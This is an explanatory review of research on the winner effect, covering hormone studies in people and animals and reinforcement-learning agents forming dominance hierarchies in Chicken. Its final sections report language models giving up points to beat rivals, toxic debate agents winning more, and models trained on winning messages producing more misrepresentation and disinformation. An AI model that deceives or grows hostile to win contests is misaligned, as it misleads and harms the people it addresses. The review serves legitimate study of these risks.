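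The rigged contests provide the best test of whether winning raises testosterone, because in the others the winners may already have differed from the losers. In the rigged contests, the effect is close to zero. But these tend to be short laboratory games that people have little reason to care about. Geniole and colleagues could not separate the effect of rigging from the effect of the setting, and they suggest that athletes respond more strongly because a real match matters to them. The gap between laboratory and field results remained when they excluded contests involving physical effort, which also raises testosterone.

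Another possible explanation involves the timing of the first saliva or blood sample. When researchers took it more than ten minutes before the contest, the difference between winners and losers was 0.59, or 0.38 after a correction for publication bias. When they took it closer to the start, the difference was only 0.09. With an early sample, the measured change includes the build-up to the contest. If people whose testosterone rises before a match are more likely to win it, winners will show a larger rise even if winning has no effect on the hormone.

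The pattern has also reversed over time. John Archer's 2006 meta-analysis of 12 results found a difference of 0.38 in laboratory contests and 0.05 in sport. Small samples may explain the reversal. Geniole and colleagues calculated that a typical laboratory study of men would have had a 13% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.15. They also found a larger number of statistically significant results than such small studies should have produced, which may reflect publication bias.

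Some individual experiments are less consistent than their summaries suggest. *Winning, losing, mood, and testosterone* (1992) reports two experiments in which male students won or lost $5 by chance, and concludes that the winners ended up with more testosterone. Geniole and colleagues calculated that the difference between winners and losers in how much testosterone changed was zero in the first experiment, with 28 men, and 0.26 in the second, with 70.

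### Aggression after a rigged win

In *Changes in testosterone mediate the effect of winning on subsequent aggressive behaviour* (Carré, Campbell and colleagues, 2013), 237 students played a boxing or volleyball video game controlled by body movements. The researchers randomly gave each student a very easy or very difficult computer opponent, so that half won and half lost.

Each student then played a second game for money. The partner, supposedly another student of the same sex, was a computer program that kept stealing the student's points. Pressing one button 100 times earned a point, pressing a second ten times took a point from the partner, and pressing a third ten times protected the student's own points. Students could not keep any points they stole, so the researchers treated stealing as aggression, after adjusting for how much each student used the other two buttons.

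Winning had no significant overall effect on aggression. It did affect men's testosterone. After the game, male winners had higher levels than male losers, by about a fifth of the men's average starting level. Winning made no difference to women's testosterone. Men whose testosterone rose more were also more aggressive, whether they had won or lost.

Carré and colleagues conclude that winning made men more aggressive by raising their testosterone. Such an indirect effect can exist without an overall effect if something else offsets it. For example, losing might make people aggressive by frustrating them. The losers did find the game much more frustrating, but frustration did not predict aggression, so this explanation has little support here.

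The conclusion is also uncertain because the researchers randomly assigned students to win or lose, but did not randomise how much their testosterone rose. Men who cared more about the game might have had both a larger rise and a stronger urge to retaliate, even if testosterone did not cause the retaliation.

### Choosing to compete again

*Testosterone change after losing predicts the decision to compete again* (Mehta and Josephs, 2006) also found that men whose testosterone rose after losing a rigged contest were more likely to choose another contest than men whose testosterone fell. Among winners, the change in testosterone was unrelated to the choice. Geniole and colleagues' figures for the study, based on 27 losers and 23 winners, show almost no difference in how winners' and losers' testosterone changed. The study therefore does not support the idea that winning raises testosterone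 and so makes people want to compete again.

Carré, Putnam and McCormick (2009) note that in their earlier work, changes in testosterone and aggression during a competition predicted whether people then chose a new competitive task. In their 2009 experiment they studied later aggression instead and, like Mehta and Josephs, found a link between testosterone and later behaviour in losers but not winners. They suggest this was because participants in both experiments could only compete with or retaliate against the person they had just faced, and a winner has little to gain from beating the same person again. In a 2013 experiment, Carré and colleagues used a new opponent and found the link in winners too.

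The results for women are different. Mehta, Jones and Josephs found in *The Social Endocrinology of Dominance* that women who started with high testosterone tended to repeat a competitive task if they had won and avoid it if they had lost. In women with low testosterone, winning or losing made no difference. The biosocial model would predict this pattern, but it appeared in only some of the women and was linked to their usual testosterone level rather than a rise after winning.

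### Giving men testosterone

If a rise in testosterone makes men more competitive, giving them the hormone should do the same. In *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues tested this in 1,000 men. Half took a dose of testosterone through the nose and half took a placebo. The men then did tasks that measured competitiveness, willingness to take risks, and generosity or fairness towards others. Testosterone had no significant effect on any of the nine main outcomes.

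A trial with 500 men in each group would detect a difference as small as 0.18 standard deviations about 80% of the time at the usual 5% threshold. The result is also more convincing because the researchers included Carré, Mehta and Geniole, whose earlier work had linked testosterone to competition. Carré told the science news site PsyPost that the result directly challenges the idea that short-term changes in testosterone explain why some people compete more or take bigger risks. PsyPost reports that Amos Nadler and colleagues also found no increase in willingness to compete, confidence or risk-taking in two smaller placebo-controlled experiments.

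These trials did not measure the kind of aggression that Carré and colleagues studied in 2013. They also gave men a single dose, and Gideon Nave, one of the researchers in the large trial, told Knowledge at Wharton that the hormone could also affect behaviour in other ways. For example, testosterone might make people keener to compete only if they have already won, a possibility that Fuxjager and colleagues raised for other animals. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign men to win or lose, then give half of each group the hormone.

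### Losers who aim higher

Losing can make people more ambitious. In *The Impact of Losing in a Competition* (Buser, 2014), 202 students at the University of Amsterdam spent four minutes adding up sets of five two-digit numbers. Each competed against a random opponent, and the winner stood to earn €2 per correct answer and the loser nothing. Two-thirds of the students then learned whether they had won. Because opponents were random, two people with the same score could get different results by luck.

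Before a second round, each student chose a target between 1 and 20. A student who chose 10 would earn €10 for getting at least ten answers right and nothing for getting fewer. The table compares losers with winners who had the same first-round score.

| Losers compared with winners | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Target chosen | 0.95 higher | 0.10 higher |
| Correct answers in the second round | 0.05 fewer | 1.65 fewer |
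| Chance of reaching the target | 18 points lower | 16 points lower |

Men who lost set significantly higher targets but did not perform better, while women who lost kept similar targets but scored significantly lower. Both groups became more likely to miss their targets, although this increase was significant only when Buser combined the sexes. The sex difference in targets was only marginally significant (p ≈ 0.10).

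Unlike many human experiments, this one had a neutral group, made up of students who did not learn their result. Winners chose about the same targets as this group, so there was no sign that winning made people seek harder challenges. But winning did improve performance. Winners got about one more answer right than the neutral group, while losers did no better or worse than it.

The second round had no opponent, so choosing a hard target was not quite the same as seeking a contest. The students' self-reported competitiveness did not predict the targets they chose, which suggests that wanting a challenge is different from wanting to beat someone.

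Losing might make people try for more for several reasons. A person who has just lost €10 may accept a risky bet because it offers a chance to break even. Buser prevented this by paying students for only one of the two rounds, chosen at random, so nobody could use the second to recover money lost in the first. Losing may also make people angry, and other experiments have found that anger makes people take more risks. Buser also suggests that men may blame a defeat on bad luck or lack of effort, while women may take it as a sign that they lack talent. A man who thinks he was unlucky has no reason to lower his target, though this doesn't explain why he would raise it.

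People may also have a fixed goal, such as winning one of two rounds. They can then relax after winning the first, but must win the second if they lose the first. Necker and Paetzel (2022), in *The Effect of Losing and Winning on Cheating and Effort*, found some support for this in two-round contests, where first-round losers increased their effort more than first-round winners did. Among people who lost the second round, those who had won the first were more satisfied than those who had lost both.

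Killifish, by contrast, become less likely to start a confrontation after a defeat. One reason for the difference may be that a beaten fish risks injury if it fights again, while the students risked only a few euros.

### Do winners cheat?

*Winning a competition predicts dishonest behavior* (Schurr and Ritov, 2016) reported that people who had won a contest were more likely to steal from someone else in an unrelated game. Participants first competed at an estimation task. They then rolled two dice under a cup that only they could look into, and took one Israeli shekel from a packet of 12 for each spot they had rolled. Whatever they left went to another participant. The average roll of two dice is 7, so if a group takes more than 7 shekels on average, some of its members probably cheated, though nobody can tell which ones.

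Winners took an average of 8.75 shekels, according to Pacific Standard's *Winners Become Cheaters*. A group that had not competed took 7.13, and the losers' average did not differ significantly from 7. People who knew they had won by chance took about 6. Schurr and Ritov concluded that beating someone gives people a sense of entitlement, which makes cheating easier to justify.

Schurr and Ritov found that people who recalled winning a competition felt more entitled. In a commentary on *Winning a competition predicts dishonest behavior*, Wu, Blue and Clark (2017) pointed out that the experiments never tested whether people who felt more entitled cheated more. They proposed testosterone as an alternative explanation, but did not test it either.

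Colman, Pulford and colleagues (2022), in *Does competitive winning increase subsequent cheating?*, raised more basic objections. The comparison group had only 23 people, too few to reliably detect even a medium-sized amount of cheating, and the researchers had not randomly assigned people to it. The difference between winners and losers could also have arisen because losing made people more honest.

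Colman and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 259 students. They chose an unfamiliar visual task so that people could not easily judge how well they had done. Half the competitors faced an accomplice who deliberately scored zero, and half faced one who got everything right. A control group did the same task without competing. In a second experiment, 275 students took part online and reported how many heads they got in ten coin tosses. This experiment had two control groups, because in the first one only the competitors had a partner who would lose money if they cheated.

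| | Average dice claim (175p if honest) | Average heads claimed (5 if honest) |
|---|---|---|
| Winners | 213p | 5.73 |
| Losers | 204p | 5.68 |
| Did not compete, no partner | 203p | 5.31 |
| Did not compete, had a partner | not tested | 5.88 |

Every group cheated a little, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant in either experiment. Winners claimed about 10p more than the control group, or 0.4 spots on the dice, with a margin of error of about 0.8 spots. The original difference was 1.62 spots, so an effect that large is unlikely. Winners in the online experiment also did not feel significantly more entitled than anyone else.

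A difference in design might explain the failure to replicate. Schurr and Ritov's participants knew that the money they left would go to someone who had not played the dice game, and the winners may have felt that this person had not earned it. Colman and colleagues accept this possibility, but note that the effect would then apply only in very unusual circumstances.

Necker and Paetzel found the opposite of the original result. About 380 people competed in two rounds at finding pairs of numbers that add up to 10. They reported their own scores, which the researchers later checked against the answer sheets. First-round losers exaggerated their scores more in the second round, while winners tended to exaggerate less. Cheating was more useful here than in the dice game because it could win the next contest.

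Some of this change might have happened even if winning and losing had no effect. Exaggerating a score helped people win the first round, so the winners probably included many who had cheated more than they usually would and who would tend to cheat less the next time. The experiments by Colman and colleagues avoid this problem through random assignment, so they are a better test of what winning does.

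Winners may even become more generous. Buser describes one experiment in which they were more likely than losers to give ten cents to charity, and another in which they contributed slightly more to a shared fund. But winners may also expect more for themselves. *The role of social status and testosterone in human conspicuous consumption* reports that winning or losing a Tetris contest affected people's choice of high-status products and their demands for fair treatment. The researchers suggest that winners felt entitled to more, but did not measure entitlement and found no support for testosterone as the explanation.

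### Traders and leaders

The neuroscientist Ian Robertson, in his book *The Winner Effect*, and John Coates, a Wall Street trader turned neuroscientist, have popularised the idea that success makes people more likely to succeed again. Robertson applies it to leaders and Coates to financial traders. The hormonal version of the argument is that a win raises testosterone, which makes the winner bolder and more likely to win again, until repeated wins make them reckless. The evidence is different for each step.

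| Step | Evidence in people | Evidence in animals |
|---|---|---|
| A win raises testosterone | Often in sport, hardly at all in rigged contests | Found in California mice but not in killifish |
| The rise makes the winner bolder | Correlations in small studies, but no effect of one dose on risk-taking or competitiveness in 1,000 men | Injections made California mice attack sooner |
| The rise helps bring the next win | A correlation between testosterone and profit in traders | Experiments in tilapia and California mice |
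| Repeated wins keep testosterone high and lead to reckless choices | A hypothesis | Long winning streaks may make mice impulsive, but testosterone has not been shown to be the reason |

The trader evidence comes mainly from *Endogenous steroids and financial risk taking on a London trading floor* (Coates and Herbert, 2008), which found that a trader's morning testosterone predicted how much money he would make that day. This fits the third step, but it doesn't show that profits raise testosterone, because testosterone was measured before the day's trading. Sleeping well might also have raised both a trader's testosterone and his profits on some days.

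The study followed 17 men for eight days, according to Live Science's *Testosterone Fuels Stock Market Success*, so it could not show what happens to traders over months of success. National Geographic's *Testosterone-fuelled traders make higher profits* adds that the market was unusually calm at the time. The researchers speculated that constantly raised testosterone leads to irrational risks, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research provides insight into irrational decision making during crashes and bubbles*. Coates, Gurnell and Sarnyai also call their account a hypothesis in a later review, *From molecule to market*.

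Herbert and other researchers later tested part of it in the laboratory. In *Cortisol and testosterone increase financial risk taking and may destabilize markets* (Cueva, Roberts and colleagues, 2015), 142 people traded an asset with an expected value of £1. Their natural testosterone did not significantly predict how much they traded, how far their prices differed from £1 or how much profit they made. The researchers then gave 41 young men testosterone gel over two days and, on another occasion, a placebo. The men invested 46% more in the riskier of two types of stock after the gel than after the placebo, apparently because they were more optimistic about prices.

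That result was only just significant (p = 0.046), and the trial of 1,000 men, which used a single nasal dose, found no effect on risk-taking. The gel might have had an effect because the men used it for longer, or the smaller experiment's result might have been a false positive. Neither experiment tested whether a profitable trade raises testosterone enough to affect the next trade.

Cueva and colleagues found more consistent evidence for the stress hormone cortisol. Men with more cortisol before trading traded more in the first period. In another 34 men, a dose of cortisol increased investment in riskier stocks by 70%. Coates and Herbert had found that traders' cortisol rose when their results became more variable and the market more volatile. Hormones might therefore contribute to financial instability through stress, even when traders aren't winning.

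The closest hormonal evidence on leaders comes from voters, whose testosterone Stanton and colleagues (2009) measured on election night. Geniole and colleagues calculated that the difference between supporters of the winner and the loser was 0.14 in 57 men and zero in 106 women. Leaders gain power, money and deferential staff when they win, and any of these could make them overconfident without a change in testosterone. Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers would reduce the problem that winners and losers differ to begin with, but it would not separate the effect of winning from that of holding office.

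## What do artificial agents trained on reward do in repeated contests?

The effect of winning is easier to isolate in a reward-trained agent than in a leader or a trader, because the agent has no hormones and the researcher sets the reward for a win. A reward-trained agent is an AI system trained by reinforcement learning to earn more of a numerical reward. Training changes its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions.

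In an early experiment, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (*Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024) trained 300 groups of six agents to play Chicken, a game in which each player either presses or yields. In every round, the program split each group into three random pairs, and each pair played once. Each agent saw only a number identifying its opponent. The agents received the following rewards:

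| | Opponent yields | Opponent presses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent yields | 0 | −2 |
| Agent presses | 5 | −10 |

Each agent had its own neural network, which the researchers trained with proximal policy optimization. This standard method makes an action more likely if it brought more reward than expected, and limits how much the policy can change at once. The agents got no bonus for rank or for winning itself.

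An agent wins a round if it presses and its opponent yields. Agents playing Chicken can't press harder or decline a contest, so this experiment can show whether winners win again, but not whether they fight harder or seek out contests.

### How a small difference becomes a fixed role

If an agent's opponent presses with probability q, pressing earns an average of 5(1 − q) − 10q = 5 − 15q, and yielding earns an average of −2q. The advantage of pressing is the difference, 5 − 13q, which is positive when the opponent presses less than 5/13 of the time, or about 38%.

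If both agents press exactly 5/13 of the time, neither can gain by changing. But this balance is unstable. Suppose chance leaves agent A pressing 40% of the time and agent B 36%. On average, pressing now earns A slightly more reward than not pressing, and earns B slightly less. In the next table, each agent's tendency to press is measured on the logistic scale used earlier for the tendency to fight. At each update, it changes by p(1 − p) × the advantage of pressing, where p is the agent's current chance of pressing. This is a simplified version of the agents' learning, without the random variation.

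| Updates | A presses | B presses | Advantage of pressing for A | Advantage of pressing for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 36% | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 45% | 33% | +0.7 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 57% | 23% | +2.0 | −2.4 |
| 6 | 80% | 10% | +3.6 | −5.4 |
| 10 | 95% | 3% | +4.6 | −7.4 |

The more A presses, the more B loses by pressing, and the more B yields, the more A gains by pressing, so eventually A always presses and B always yields. Neither can then do better by switching alone, because B would get −10 instead of −2 if it pressed, and A would get 0 instead of 5 if it yielded.

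The agents don't have to start near 38%. If both begin by pressing half the time, pressing loses each of them 1.5 points on average, so both press less until they approach 38%, where any small difference between them starts to grow. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) reports the same outcome for two simple learners in Chicken, where small differences in their starting settings determined which one pressed.

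The 38% threshold depends on the rewards. If each agent lost 4 points in a collision instead of 10, pressing would earn more than yielding until the opponent pressed 71% of the time. If each lost less than the 2 points an agent loses by yielding, pressing would always earn more and neither agent would learn to yield. Leimar and Bshary's simulated animals likewise stopped submitting when fights carried no risk of injury or death.

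### From pairs to ranks

All 300 groups settled into a stable hierarchy. Rachum and colleagues counted one agent as dominant over another if the first pressed at least 55 percentage points more often when the two met. Six agents form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible patterns of dominance. The groups produced 248 of these patterns, 17 of which contained cycles. No pattern appeared in more than three groups.

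Luck seems to have decided which agent got which rank. There are 720 ways to rank six agents in a line. If each cyclic pattern appeared once, the other 283 groups produced 231 different rankings. About 234 would be expected if all 720 were equally likely.

Luck acting independently in each pair cannot explain why so few of the hierarchies had cycles. If a coin toss had decided each of the 15 relationships, only 720 of the 32,768 possible patterns, or about 2%, would be linear. In the experiment, 17 cyclic patterns appeared at most three times each, so no more than 51 groups had cycles and at least 83% were linear. Agents that came to dominate one opponent must therefore have tended to dominate others too.

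There are two likely reasons. Some networks may have started out slightly more likely to press against everyone, and training may then have increased the difference. Or an agent that learned to press against one opponent may have become more likely to press against the others, which would resemble a winner effect. Unlike hens, the agents could not have inferred their rank by watching other contests, because they saw only their own opponent's number.

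As in groups of hens, the agents' overall rates of pressing were roughly evenly spaced from the top rank to the bottom. For the agents this is mostly arithmetic, since one that dominates three of its five opponents presses against 60% of them, and one that dominates two presses against 40%. In both 30 groups of 12 agents and 20 groups of 12 male mice, the top and bottom ranks were least likely to be part of a cycle. But the researchers had chosen the learning rate that made the agents most like the mice, so the match is weak evidence of a shared process. In preliminary tests, faster learning made ranks unstable, and agents held one rank for a while before moving to another.

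### When agents cannot tell opponents apart

Rachum and colleagues tested whether the agents needed to recognise one another by sometimes replacing the opponent's number with a random one. They tried 11 levels of accuracy, from always random to always correct, and trained ten groups at each. The less accurate the numbers were, the smaller the difference in pressing between the two agents in a pair, and the weaker the hierarchy.

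An agent that can't tell its opponents apart can't press against those below it and yield to those above. The rewards would still favour different roles. In a group of six, the stable arrangement is for two agents to press against everyone and four to yield to everyone. Pressing brings more reward than yielding when an agent meets pressers in less than 38% of its contests. Each presser meets the other presser in 20% of its contests, and each yielder meets a presser in 40%, so no agent would gain by switching roles. This would leave a clear winner in 8 of the 15 pairs but no order among the four yielders.

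*Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) reports a split of this kind in a much larger simulation. In it, 200,000 agents played the Hawk–Dove game, a version of Chicken, with a new random opponent at every step and no way to recognise anyone. Most agents gradually came to press nearly every time or yield nearly every time. The average across the population settled where pressing and yielding brought equal rewards. *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a journal version of the same work.

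Each agent had a single tendency to press, so every encounter affected how it treated the next stranger. Suppose each side loses 1 in a collision, an agent gains 2 by pressing against a yielder, and two yielders gain 1 each. Under Bouteiller and colleagues' learning rule, an agent that presses half the time will press 57% of the time after meeting an opponent that presses 20% of the time, but 43% of the time after meeting one that presses 80% of the time.

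The carry-over to new opponents was built in, although it looks very much like a winner effect. An agent with only one tendency cannot respond differently to different opponents. The program also calculated each update from the opponent's chance of pressing, so the agents learned from the average result of playing that opponent many times, not from actual wins.

Once the population is balanced, pressing and yielding bring the same average reward, so an agent's tendency to press probably drifts depending on which opponents it happens to meet. Agents that press almost always or almost never change very little at each step, and they tend to stay that way. After 10,000 steps, it was still unclear whether every agent would end up at one extreme or the other.

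*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes a stronger claim about such populations. It works through the same rewards and finds that half the agents should press. It concludes that agents competing for a resource will settle at the ratio set by the rewards, and that changing the ratio means changing the environment rather than the learning algorithm. But the ratio also depends on who meets whom. Bouteiller and colleagues point out that if the same two agents always met, each pair would end up with one presser and one yielder. Half of all choices would then be to press, whatever the exact rewards. With the rewards in the six-agent experiment, anonymous agents in a large population should press 38% of the time, compared with 50% for agents that have settled who is dominant in each pair.

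The learning algorithm can also affect the outcome. *Stable mixing in hawk-dove games under best experienced payoff dynamics* examines two populations that play against each other. Earlier research had found that one population would come to press and the other to yield from almost any starting point. If players instead occasionally revise their choice based on a few past results, both populations can settle on a mixture of pressing and yielding, so pressers continue to meet each other in contests.

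### How newcomers learned an old hierarchy

The best evidence that experience carried over between opponents comes from an experiment on passing hierarchies to new groups. Rachum and colleagues placed some agents from a trained group with untrained agents, each of which took the number of the agent it replaced. They compared the relationships among the newcomers with those among their predecessors. With only two experienced agents in the group, the four newcomers matched their predecessors in a median of 80% of these relationships, whereas chance alone would give about 50%.

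The researchers propose that experienced agents enforce the old order. They keep pressing against the numbers they used to dominate, so a newcomer with one of those numbers gets −10 whenever it presses back. This explains how newcomers learn to treat experienced agents, but it doesn't fully explain how newcomers form a ranking among themselves, because experienced agents take no part in contests between two newcomers.

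Suppose an experienced agent ranked third in the old group, and two newcomers are given the identifying numbers of the agents that ranked second and fifth. The experienced agent yields to the first newcomer and presses against the second, so the first learns that pressing is rewarded and the second learns to yield. If the first newcomer then tends to dominate the second, as the old second-ranked agent dominated the fifth, each newcomer must have applied some of what it learned from the experienced agent to its contests with the other.

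A rough calculation shows how strong this carry-over could have been. In a linear hierarchy, the experienced agents treat two newcomers differently only if at least one experienced agent ranked between the newcomers' predecessors. With two experienced agents chosen at random, this is true of half of all newcomer pairs on average. If all of those pairs kept the old order because of carry-over and the rest were ordered by chance, the newcomers would match the old hierarchy in 75% of cases. The median of 80% is close to that, although a median and an average can differ.

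This experiment also comes close to rigging the first fight. The researchers chose at random which experienced agents to keep, and a newcomer's number did not depend on its untrained network. A newcomer's position therefore determined whether it met mostly yielding or mostly pressing opponents, whatever its starting tendency. Carry-over thus explains the newcomers' hierarchy better than initial differences do. It may also help explain the many linear hierarchies in the original 300 groups, but the newcomers learned at ten times the original rate, and larger updates might carry over more.

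### Does this count as a winner effect?

Whether the agents show a winner effect depends partly on the definition. *Individual recognition, dominance hierarchies and winner and loser effects* (Dugatkin and Earley, 2004) defines it as a higher chance of winning an aggressive interaction because of earlier victories, and does not specify the opponent. The six-agent groups seem to meet this definition, since an agent that beats a particular opponent learns to press against that opponent more.

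Under the strict definition, however, that could just be learning about one opponent. Leimar and McNamara list individual recognition and winner–loser effects as separate factors that can each contribute to a hierarchy. An agent that sees its opponent's number could learn to press against number 3 and yield to number 5 without changing its response to anyone else. The newcomer experiment suggests that what the agents learned about one opponent at least partly affected how they responded to others, but it is not a strict test, for two reasons.

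The newcomers met each other from the start of their training, so each also learned directly from the other. The researchers did not measure how an agent behaved the first time it met an opponent after winning against someone else. Losing alone could also explain the result, if newcomers that met pressing opponents became readier to yield while those that met yielding opponents did not become readier to press in general.

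These agents also differ from animals in when a win affects their behaviour. The program updated the networks only after every 512 rounds, in which each pair met about 100 times on average. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so a win could not affect the next contest unless an update came in between. Once training stopped, further wins would have had no effect. A cricket fights harder within minutes of a victory and returns to normal within 20 minutes.

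### Controls that would settle the question

A strict test is easier to run on artificial agents than on animals, because a researcher can make exact copies of a network. Suppose the researcher copies one untrained agent many times and randomly assigns each copy a training partner with fixed behaviour. Some partners always yield, some always press, and the rest press 5/13 of the time, so that pressing and yielding bring the same reward on average. The researcher then stops all learning and pairs each copy with an opponent whose number it has never seen. The next table shows how each trained copy's pressing should compare with that of an untrained copy.

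| Training partner | If agents learn a separate response to each opponent | If learning carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Always yields | No change | More pressing |
| Presses 5/13 of the time | No change | Little or no change |
| Always presses | No change | Less pressing |

The copies start out identical, so differences in ability cannot bias the result. The middle group serves as the neutral comparison that most experiments on people lacked.

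The experimenter should also measure wins, because pressing more often does not always produce more wins. Against an opponent that presses 20% of the time, raising an agent's own rate from 40% to 80% doubles its wins from 32% to 64% of rounds, but also doubles its collisions from 8% to 16%. Against an opponent that always presses, the same increase adds no wins.

A further control would replace the neural networks with tables that store a separate value for each opponent. What an agent learned against one opponent could then not carry over to another. If no agent started out generally readier to press than the others, only about 2% of six-agent groups should form linear hierarchies. If most groups were still linear, something other than carry-over would have to explain the original result.

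Some tools for testing whether artificial agents show a winner effect already exist. *Chicken Coop*, the program behind the six-agent experiment, is public and includes the test that scrambles opponents' numbers. Melting Pot, a collection of games for testing how trained agents behave with unfamiliar partners, includes versions of Chicken. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes tests with partners trained mostly to press or mostly to yield. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) adds a partner that yields for a while and then starts pressing. An agent does well in that test if it presses at first and yields once its partner starts pressing, so the test could show whether earlier success makes an agent slow to back down. These tests score how well agents adapt, so to measure a winner effect, researchers would also need to control whether the agents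 had won before.

### Other agents trained in contests

Later research seems not to have tested the dominance result directly. Rachum and colleagues published the work in a conference volume in 2025, and Rachum (2025), in *Research update*, described moving on to agents that form teams. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) compared agents with and without information about their opponent's identity, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both groups went through broadly similar phases of cooperation and exploitation. In a single round of that game, exploiting the other player earns a higher reward whatever the other does, so the rewards do not push one agent to press and the other to yield, as the rewards in Chicken do.

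The closest parallel to early success leading to assertive behaviour comes from a task without fighting. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two agents to cross a grid to the opposite side. Their paths crossed, and they received a large penalty for colliding and a small one for each step. Whichever agent reached its target first during training learned to go straight, and the other learned to step aside or wait, although they could have shared the work of avoiding each other.

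The first success may have caused that difference, since an agent that had found its target could start shortening its route while the other was still searching. But Reddi and Vinnicombe did not randomly choose which agent succeeded first, and an agent that found the target early may already have been moving more directly. Their result shows how an early lead could turn into a fixed role between two agents. They never paired the straight-moving agent with a new partner, so the result does not show that a winner would also push past an unfamiliar agent.

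Some agents press because they can predict how their opponents will learn. Bouteiller and colleagues tested LOLA, a method in which an agent considers how its behaviour will change its opponent's next policy. When a LOLA agent played against a copy of itself, it came to press 70% of the time, more than was good for either side. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, such a learner could steer its opponent towards yielding if it assumed that the opponent learned quickly. This differs from the winner effect because the agent presses to change its rival's behaviour and does not need an earlier win. In the population of 200,000, LOLA brought no clear advantage. When half the agents used it and half used ordinary learning, both kinds were equally common among the pressers.

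In other studies, researchers rewarded winning directly. *Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* (2025) describes simulated animals, divided into tribes, that gather bricks and can attack one another. At first, winning helped only indirectly, because the loser dropped its brick and could not act for 5 to 50 seconds, which left more bricks for the winner's tribe. The researcher wanted enough combat for some individuals to specialise in attack and defence, and got it by adding a direct reward for each win. This shows that the value of winning affects how much agents fight, but not that one win leads to another. The stronger animal always won, so strength alone could explain any repeated victories.

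Most experiments that measure aggression in artificial agents compare environments or stages of training and don't examine what happens after a win. The six-agent experiment adapted its approach to measuring aggressiveness from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), which found that a game's settings affected how cooperative its agents became. In one of that paper's games, two wolves hunt the same prey, and under some settings the rewards have the same structure as Chicken. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) found that most agents in two resource-gathering games went through a temporary phase in which they fired at others much more often. Firing may have become more common because it had just succeeded, or because the agents were still trying out their options. To distinguish between these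 explanations, researchers would have to let chance decide which shots succeed, then compare how often agents fire after successful and unsuccessful shots.

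## Could an AI agent escalate after success without wanting status?

The agents that played Chicken learned to press even though they received no bonus for rank, so an AI system might escalate after success without wanting status. The argument for this has three premises.

1. Winning, or gaining control of something, brings the agent reward.
2. Training strengthens the behaviour that came before the reward.
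3. The strengthened behaviour spreads to new opponents and to contests the agent could avoid.

Evolution made the first premise true of animals, because winners often get food and mates, and attacking may be rewarding in itself. An AI system's designers choose its reward, so the premise holds there if they reward winning or something that is easier to get by winning. The second premise is almost a definition of reinforcement learning. The third depends on the agent and how it was trained.

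If all three hold, training will make the agent more aggressive, but its aggression won't necessarily depend on whether it just won. An agent that has learned to escalate against everyone will escalate just as much after a loss. To show a winner effect, it needs some memory of the last result and a reason to use it. Training could supply that reason if agents that won one contest were usually strong enough to win the next, because escalating further after a win would then have earned more reward. An agent that learned this rule would still follow it after training had stopped.

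### What a status motive would add

An agent with a status motive might give up points for a higher rank that brings no other benefit, but one that has only learned to escalate has no reason to.

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, gave language models choices of this kind. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on large amounts of text. One set of options gave the model and its rival the following points.

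| Option | Model's points | Rival's points | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 |

A model that is only maximizing its own points should choose A. Choosing D instead earns it six fewer points but puts it five points ahead of its rival rather than two behind. The researchers tested eight models, told them partway through whether they were ahead or behind, and let them change their choice. Some models gave up points to reduce the rival's advantage, while others took as many points as they could.

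This comes close to testing for a status motive, but the instructions presented the game as an evaluation, so a model that learns it is behind may reasonably assume that its position affects the result. A cleaner test would be to tell the models that only their own points counted. The game also doesn't test for a winner effect, because the models had not won or lost an earlier contest.

Learned escalation could turn into a status motive. If high rank came with reward throughout training, an agent might learn to pursue rank itself, much as some people come to value money beyond what it buys. It would then give up points for rank even though its designers never rewarded rank. The three premises explain how escalation could begin without a status motive, but they don't rule out the agent acquiring one later.

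### When does winning pay?

Aggression can help a language model win debates. *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) reports simulations in which toxic agents won between 60% and 75% of the time, depending on the model and the side it argued. If designers rewarded a model for winning such debates, training would probably make it more hostile. There may be a limit to how much hostility the reward would favour, because in one of the three models, moderately or heavily toxic agents won less often than mildly toxic ones.

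Reward can also favour restraint. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, describes an experiment at OpenAI that used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and awareness of unequal power. A model trained this way could learn to yield or cooperate through the same process that teaches another model to escalate.

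Models also differ before anyone trains them for a particular contest. In a simulated society described in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), some models acted in their own interest by default, while others consistently pursued the collective good, even when this left them worse off. An agent that rarely competes has few chances to win, so reinforcement has little competitive behaviour to strengthen.

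### Training on the messages that won

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, directly on success in a contest. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two competing messages. Another language model then played 20 different audience members, who each chose between the two. El and Zou trained the first model further on the message that most of the audience preferred.

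In one version of this training, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. The table shows how often the trained models beat their untrained versions, and how often their messages were dishonest before and after training.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: wins against untrained version | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Pitches that misrepresented the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
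| Elections: wins against untrained version | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Messages with disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media: wins against untrained version | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Posts with disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

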